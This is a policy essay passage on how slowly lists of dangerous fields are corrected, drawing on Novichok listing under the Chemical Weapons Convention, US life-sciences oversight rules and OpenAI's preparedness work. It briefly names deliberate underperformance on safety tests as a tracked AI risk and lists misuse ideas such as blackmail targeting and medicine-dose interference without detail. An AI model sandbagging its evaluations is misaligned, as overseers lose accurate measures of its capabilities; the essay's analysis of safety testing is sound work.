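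AI could make the past a poor guide in another way. Someone who wants to take an idea from physics into biology normally spends years learning biology, while a general-purpose model has already been trained on text about both. The expeditions between fields that Shi and Evans found so productive could become routine, and new weapons might then come from a wider range of fields than before. Some evidence suggests that AI systems are not yet good at this. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* acknowledges that a system that pairs established concepts favors well-known topics and may miss promising emerging ones. The two experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI also found it poor at combining biological concepts into new threats. But newer models may not share these particular systems' weaknesses.

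The time between discovery and weapon may also shrink. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb would become about eight months. That is probably too short for a weapon like the nuclear bomb, which required enormous factories as well as ideas. It is more plausible for malicious software, which needs only computers.

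History may also overstate the problem, because it shows where weapons came from, not which models an assessor's tests would catch. Hahn could help discover fission without being any good at virology, but a virology test might well flag a general-purpose model capable of the same discovery. The warning would point to the wrong field, however, and the developer might filter questions about viruses while still letting the model answer anything about uranium.

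## Whether lists of dangers are corrected in time

A gap in a list of hazardous fields does little harm if somebody adds the missing field before anyone makes a weapon from it. AI developers have kept such lists for only a few years, too short a time to judge how well they correct them. Governments have kept lists of dangerous chemicals and germs for decades, and some of those lists had serious gaps. The comparison with AI is loose because these lists name substances, organisms and experiments rather than whole sciences, but their history shows how long officials take to close a gap and what makes them act.

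### A ban on every poison and a list for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, combines a broad rule with a narrow list. The rule treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal in a swimming pool but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The rule applies whether or not a chemical appears on any list, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty.

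Inspectors can't visit every chemical plant and ask about intentions, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, along with ingredients for making them. Members have to declare most facilities that work with these chemicals, and the OPCW inspects those facilities. The other two schedules cover chemicals with more peaceful uses. Airports similarly forbid passengers to bring any weapon on board, but the staff at the X-ray machine look mainly for familiar shapes.

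A developer could copy this design by forbidding its models to help with any weapon but testing them only in listed fields. The history of the Novichoks shows what can happen when the ban covers a danger that the list omits.

### Twenty-seven years off the list

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s onward. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) and *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) trace how these agents were added to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

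| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | The treaty opens for signature. Western governments know about Novichoks but leave them off the schedules |
| 2009 | A former Soviet chemist publishes their structures |
| 2011 | The OPCW's scientific advisers look into them and find nothing they can verify |
| March 2018 | Someone poisons the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok in Salisbury, England |
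| June 2018 | Two people in nearby Amesbury find a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, dies |
| November 2019 | The treaty's members agree to add Novichoks to Schedule 1 |
| June 2020 | The change takes effect |

It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty began. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments had stayed silent because they did not want to reveal how they had learned about the Soviet program, and because they feared that publicizing a new class of nerve agent would help others make it. The second reason also applies to AI. A developer that announced an unexpected field in which its model could help with weapons would alert attackers to it.

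Secrecy became a weaker excuse once the structures were public in 2009, but the schedules stayed the same for another eleven years. Members took 27 months after Salisbury to change them. Guatemala raised the possibility of a change in April 2018, and Russia asked the OPCW's staff to draft one, but only a member state could start the process. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first formal proposal in October, about seven months after Salisbury.

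Members then argued for 13 months. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack but which has always denied it, submitted a rival proposal. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the first proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February. Because Russia objected, both proposals went to the annual conference of all members. The conference accepted both after Russia dropped the part of its proposal that the OPCW's staff had judged unsuitable for Schedule 1.

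The last six months were a compulsory waiting period. Even without any objection, the change would have taken nine months, becoming final 90 days after the Council's decision and taking effect 180 days later, in October 2019. The dispute added about eight months.

The members tried to allow for variants by listing whole families of molecules, and Kelle cites an estimate that the main entries cover around 300 billion possible structures. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that at least one known family was still missing. That August, less than three months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on the schedules. It combined features of the chemicals that members had just added. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete."

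### What the ban did without the list

The Salisbury attack was illegal despite the gap, because the treaty bans any poison used as a weapon. The response therefore did not have to wait for the schedules to change. Britain could immediately accuse Russia of breaking the treaty, and OPCW laboratories could confirm which chemical the attackers had used. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

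But the ban gave little advance warning. Since Novichoks were not listed, the special duties to declare and inspect facilities did not apply to them. Kelle found that in 2018 there was no verifiable public information on how toxic they were, how to detect them or how doctors should treat victims. Because the listing came late, members also don't have to declare a Novichok facility that they dismantled before June 2020. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research center where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated.

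Earlier listing might not have prevented the attack either. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt from declaration, and a perfume bottle holds much less than that. The treaty was meant mainly to stop armies from using gas against each other, which takes tons of it. A list can therefore become outdated when people find a new use for an old weapon.

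The general ban mattered again in February 2026, when five European governments announced that tests on samples from Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, had found epibatidine, a poison from the skin of South American frogs. Lawless, writing for the Associated Press, reports that the governments accused Russia before the OPCW of breaking the treaty. The only natural toxins in Schedule 1 are ricin and saxitoxin, so the accusation relied on the general ban. FDD (2026), an American advocacy think tank, complains that Russia has faced no meaningful penalties through the OPCW, a problem that adding epibatidine to the schedules would not solve.

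An AI company's rule against helping with any weapon resembles the ban, and the company's tests of its models resemble the schedules. Under the rule, the company can close the account of a customer who is designing a new kind of weapon, if somebody notices. But the company can't learn from the rule, before releasing a model, that the model can help with such a design.

### From 15 germs to seven outcomes

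The United States has gone further and abandoned a list of organisms, though it took a long time. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) directed agencies to review research on 15 named agents and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus or botulinum toxin, if it also involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making the agent spread more easily.

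None of the 15 was a coronavirus, so this policy would not have required review of an experiment to make a coronavirus more contagious, although a separate policy from 2017 covered some work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The National Academies panel had already warned about the gaps in such lists in 2006.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) describes itself as a shift away from the "list-based approach". It keeps the seven kinds of experiment almost word for word, but calls them outcomes and applies them to any biological agent.

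| | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisms | 15 named agents and toxins | Any biological agent |
| Which research | Seven kinds of experiment | Seven outcomes, nearly identical |
| How bad it must be | A significant threat if someone misuses the results | "Significant negative societal consequences" |
| Usual response | Review and extra precautions | No federal funding |

This is close to Pannu and colleagues' recommendation to test AI models for dangerous abilities, whatever the organism. But the seven outcomes are still a list and cover only biology, so a research project on insect-sized drones would not meet any of them.

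In 2013, a public commenter on a companion policy for universities suggested dropping the 15 agents and reviewing all research that fell into the seven categories. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that officials declined because reviewing such research would be new to many institutions, but promised to reconsider once the policy was running. The government adopted something similar in 2026.

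### Why the short list lasted

Most of the people who had to use the list liked it. Of the 18 comments on how much research the 2014 policy should cover, 11 wanted the proposed scope or a smaller one, and eight warned that a wider scope would harm research. A scientist could check a list of 15 names in a minute, but deciding whether an experiment "could" have terrible consequences takes expertise, and people can disagree about the answer.

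The same objections came up again in 2023, when the White House science office asked about dropping the list. COGR, an association of research universities, predicted an "untenable burden" on scientists and reviewers, who would have to assess an unlimited number of germs and toxins. It also thought universities would reach different verdicts on the same organism. MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that advises the US government, pointed out that at some institutions one person oversees all the research and cannot be an expert on everything.

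EBRC (2023), a consortium for engineering biology, thought that some institutions might shut down research they could not review, while others might set the threshold for review so high that they missed real dangers. It also thought a wider duty could help by making all researchers think about safety, not only those who handle the listed germs.

These groups represent or advise people who would have to do the extra work, so they are likely to emphasize the burden. But the burden is real, and an AI developer would face a similar one. Its staff can run a fixed virology exam overnight, but they would need longer to decide whether a model's general skill in materials science "could" lead to mass deaths. Two developers with equally capable models might also reach different answers.

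Official reviews were slow too. The health department asked its biosecurity advisory board to evaluate the rules in January 2020. The pandemic interrupted the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, and the board did not reconvene until February 2022. Its draft report in January 2023 proposed extending the rules beyond the 15 agents. In May 2024, the government issued a wider policy that added rules for pathogens with "enhanced pandemic potential". The Trump administration suspended this policy before it took effect, according to Reason (2025). An executive order in May 2025 called for a stricter approach, and the new policy appeared 14 months later.

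### What critics say of the replacement

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but calls the new definitions too broad. The policy bans federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, if the consequences could be serious. Research that "could potentially" lead to one of them needs approval from an independent panel. The society finds the line between these two groups ambiguous, and a scientist whose research falls in the banned group can lose federal funding for up to five years. Several experts consulted by Infection Control Today (2026) also fear that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

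The 2012 policy paired a narrow trigger with a fairly mild response. Agencies usually discussed precautions with the institution and withheld money only if these were not enough. The 2026 policy widened the trigger and made the response much harsher. A false alarm can now end a project that might have led to a vaccine. The independent panel reduces this risk somewhat, but only for projects in the milder group. A developer that replaced its list of fields with a general question about consequences would do better to start with a mild response, such as an expert review.

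The new policy did close one gap before anybody was hurt. In a footnote, it adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research it bans from federal funding. The footnote came 19 months after scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Science* and, by their estimate, at least several years before anyone could make one. The government was already rewriting its rules, which surely helped. However, the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures.

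### OpenAI's search for unknown unknowns

AI developers have also looked for dangers missing from their lists. In autumn 2023, OpenAI invited the public to suggest unusual but plausible ways people could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models. OpenAI received hundreds of entries and graded them on technical rigor, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage.

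Roughly 70% of the entrants emphasized persuasion, for instance by describing how models could radicalize people online or influence elections. The announcement of the challenge had already listed "individualized persuasion" first among the risks that OpenAI's new safety team would track, which may have led entrants to focus on it.

OpenAI named nine of the ten winning ideas. They included causing a financial crisis in an important country, interfering with patients' doses of medicine, disrupting aircraft by radio and finding targets for blackmail. Some of these could kill people, but none is a new class of weapon. The format may partly explain this, because the best entries came with proofs of concept, which favored things that the models of 2023 could already do. OpenAI would also have had good reason not to publish a truly frightening idea. Still, the contest drew hundreds of entries and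 most were about a danger that was already listed, which is not encouraging for public brainstorming.

The challenge was part of a larger effort. In its draft safety framework, OpenAI (2023) admitted that its list of four risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream for "unknown unknowns". The safety team had to watch for new dangers, argue for adding them to the list, and report every month to the company's leaders, its board and an internal advisory group, with a fast track for emergencies. As written, this was a better design than any of the government procedures above, because it named the people responsible and gave them a monthly deadline.

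It isn't clear what became of the workstream. By 2025 OpenAI's list of tracked categories had shrunk from four to three and no longer included persuasion, the danger most entrants had emphasized. The company's Research Categories included one danger that the 2023 draft had not named, deliberate underperformance on safety tests, but that is not a weapon. OpenAI may have investigated other weapons and found nothing worth adding, or kept the results secret.

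### Scientists who scan for new threats

The experience of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board shows how hard it is to spot a threat from public information alone. The board advises the OPCW's director-general on developments in chemistry. It considered Novichoks in 2011, seven years before the Salisbury poisonings, while preparing a report for a treaty conference. But the published structures contradicted each other, and nothing showed that any of them were the agents that Soviet chemists had allegedly studied.

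In May 2018 the director-general asked the board to look at the subject again, and it reported within about two months. Its members still had little reliable public information, but OPCW laboratories had now confirmed the identity of the chemical from Salisbury, so nobody could dismiss the subject as rumor. The board recommended giving laboratories the data they needed to recognize the new agents and considering a change to the schedules.

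Kelle's account reflects fairly well on the board, though he thanks its former secretary for help with his paper and is not a neutral judge. The board was handicapped mainly because the governments that knew most about Novichoks had decided not to talk. More scientists or more frequent meetings would not have changed that. The experts in an AI developer's open-ended review could face the same problem if the company hid its most worrying results from them, or if the relevant weapons knowledge was classified.

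Under the 2026 US research policy, the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The policy sets deadlines for several other tasks but none for this group. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban funding for biological research that uses AI. Scientists may use computers to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution on a government list of concern is involved. Otherwise, the rules apply once they plan to make a dangerous agent.

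### How much time AI leaves

The three best-documented corrections took very different amounts of time.

| What was missing | Early warning | What prompted the change | When it came | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichoks on Schedule 1 | Western governments knew by 1993 | An attack | June 2020 | 27 years |
| Germs outside the US list of 15 | A public comment in 2013 | An official review, then a new administration | July 2026 | 13 years |
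| Mirror organisms in US research rules | Scientists' warning in December 2024 | Apparently the warning | July 2026 | 19 months |

The starting dates are debatable. Counting from the National Academies report would make the second delay 20 years, and counting from the first magazine article about the danger of mirror life would make the third 16 years. Three cases are also too few to establish an average. But in the first case, most of the delay clearly came before anyone acted. Novichoks were missing from the list for 25 years before the attack and for 27 months after it.

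A correction comes in time only if people can notice the danger, agree to list it and prepare a test before somebody has the weapon. If AI makes research $k$ times faster without speeding up the committees, that means

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{agree}} + t_{\text{test}} < \frac{t_{\text{weapon}}}{k}$$

The discovery of fission led to a bomb in six and a half years. Suppose a similar discovery happened today, everyone noticed the danger at once, and agreement took 2.25 years, as it did for members of the chemical weapons treaty after Salisbury. If AI made developing the weapon about three times as fast ($6.5 / 2.25 \approx 2.9$), the correction would come too late. At ten times the speed, the treaty's compulsory waiting periods alone would last longer than the weapon's development. The US policy requires a review only every four years.

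Mirror bacteria might need mostly knowledge and a small laboratory, so the expected decade or more of warning could shrink to a few years. A weapon that needs large factories would leave more time.

AI developers can change their lists much faster than 193 governments can amend a treaty. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all revised their policies within the past two years, and a company could add a field in an afternoon if its leaders wanted to. Preparing a test takes longer. A set of exam questions might take months, and the laboratory trial with novices in virology took over a year. A developer could shorten the delay by writing rough exams in many sciences before it has reason to worry about those fields.

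The remaining delay is the time it takes to notice a danger, which no committee schedule can shorten. Officials listed Novichoks after an attack, and waiting for an attack is not an acceptable way to learn of a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The warning about mirror bacteria worked better because the scientists who understood the danger published their reasons, so officials could act before a disaster. The first people to see such a danger in an AI model will often work for the company that wants to sell the model. They may also be right that publishing the details would help attackers, so they would need a way to tell a government in confidence. The government would need someone with the authority to add a field to the tests before the next model comes out.
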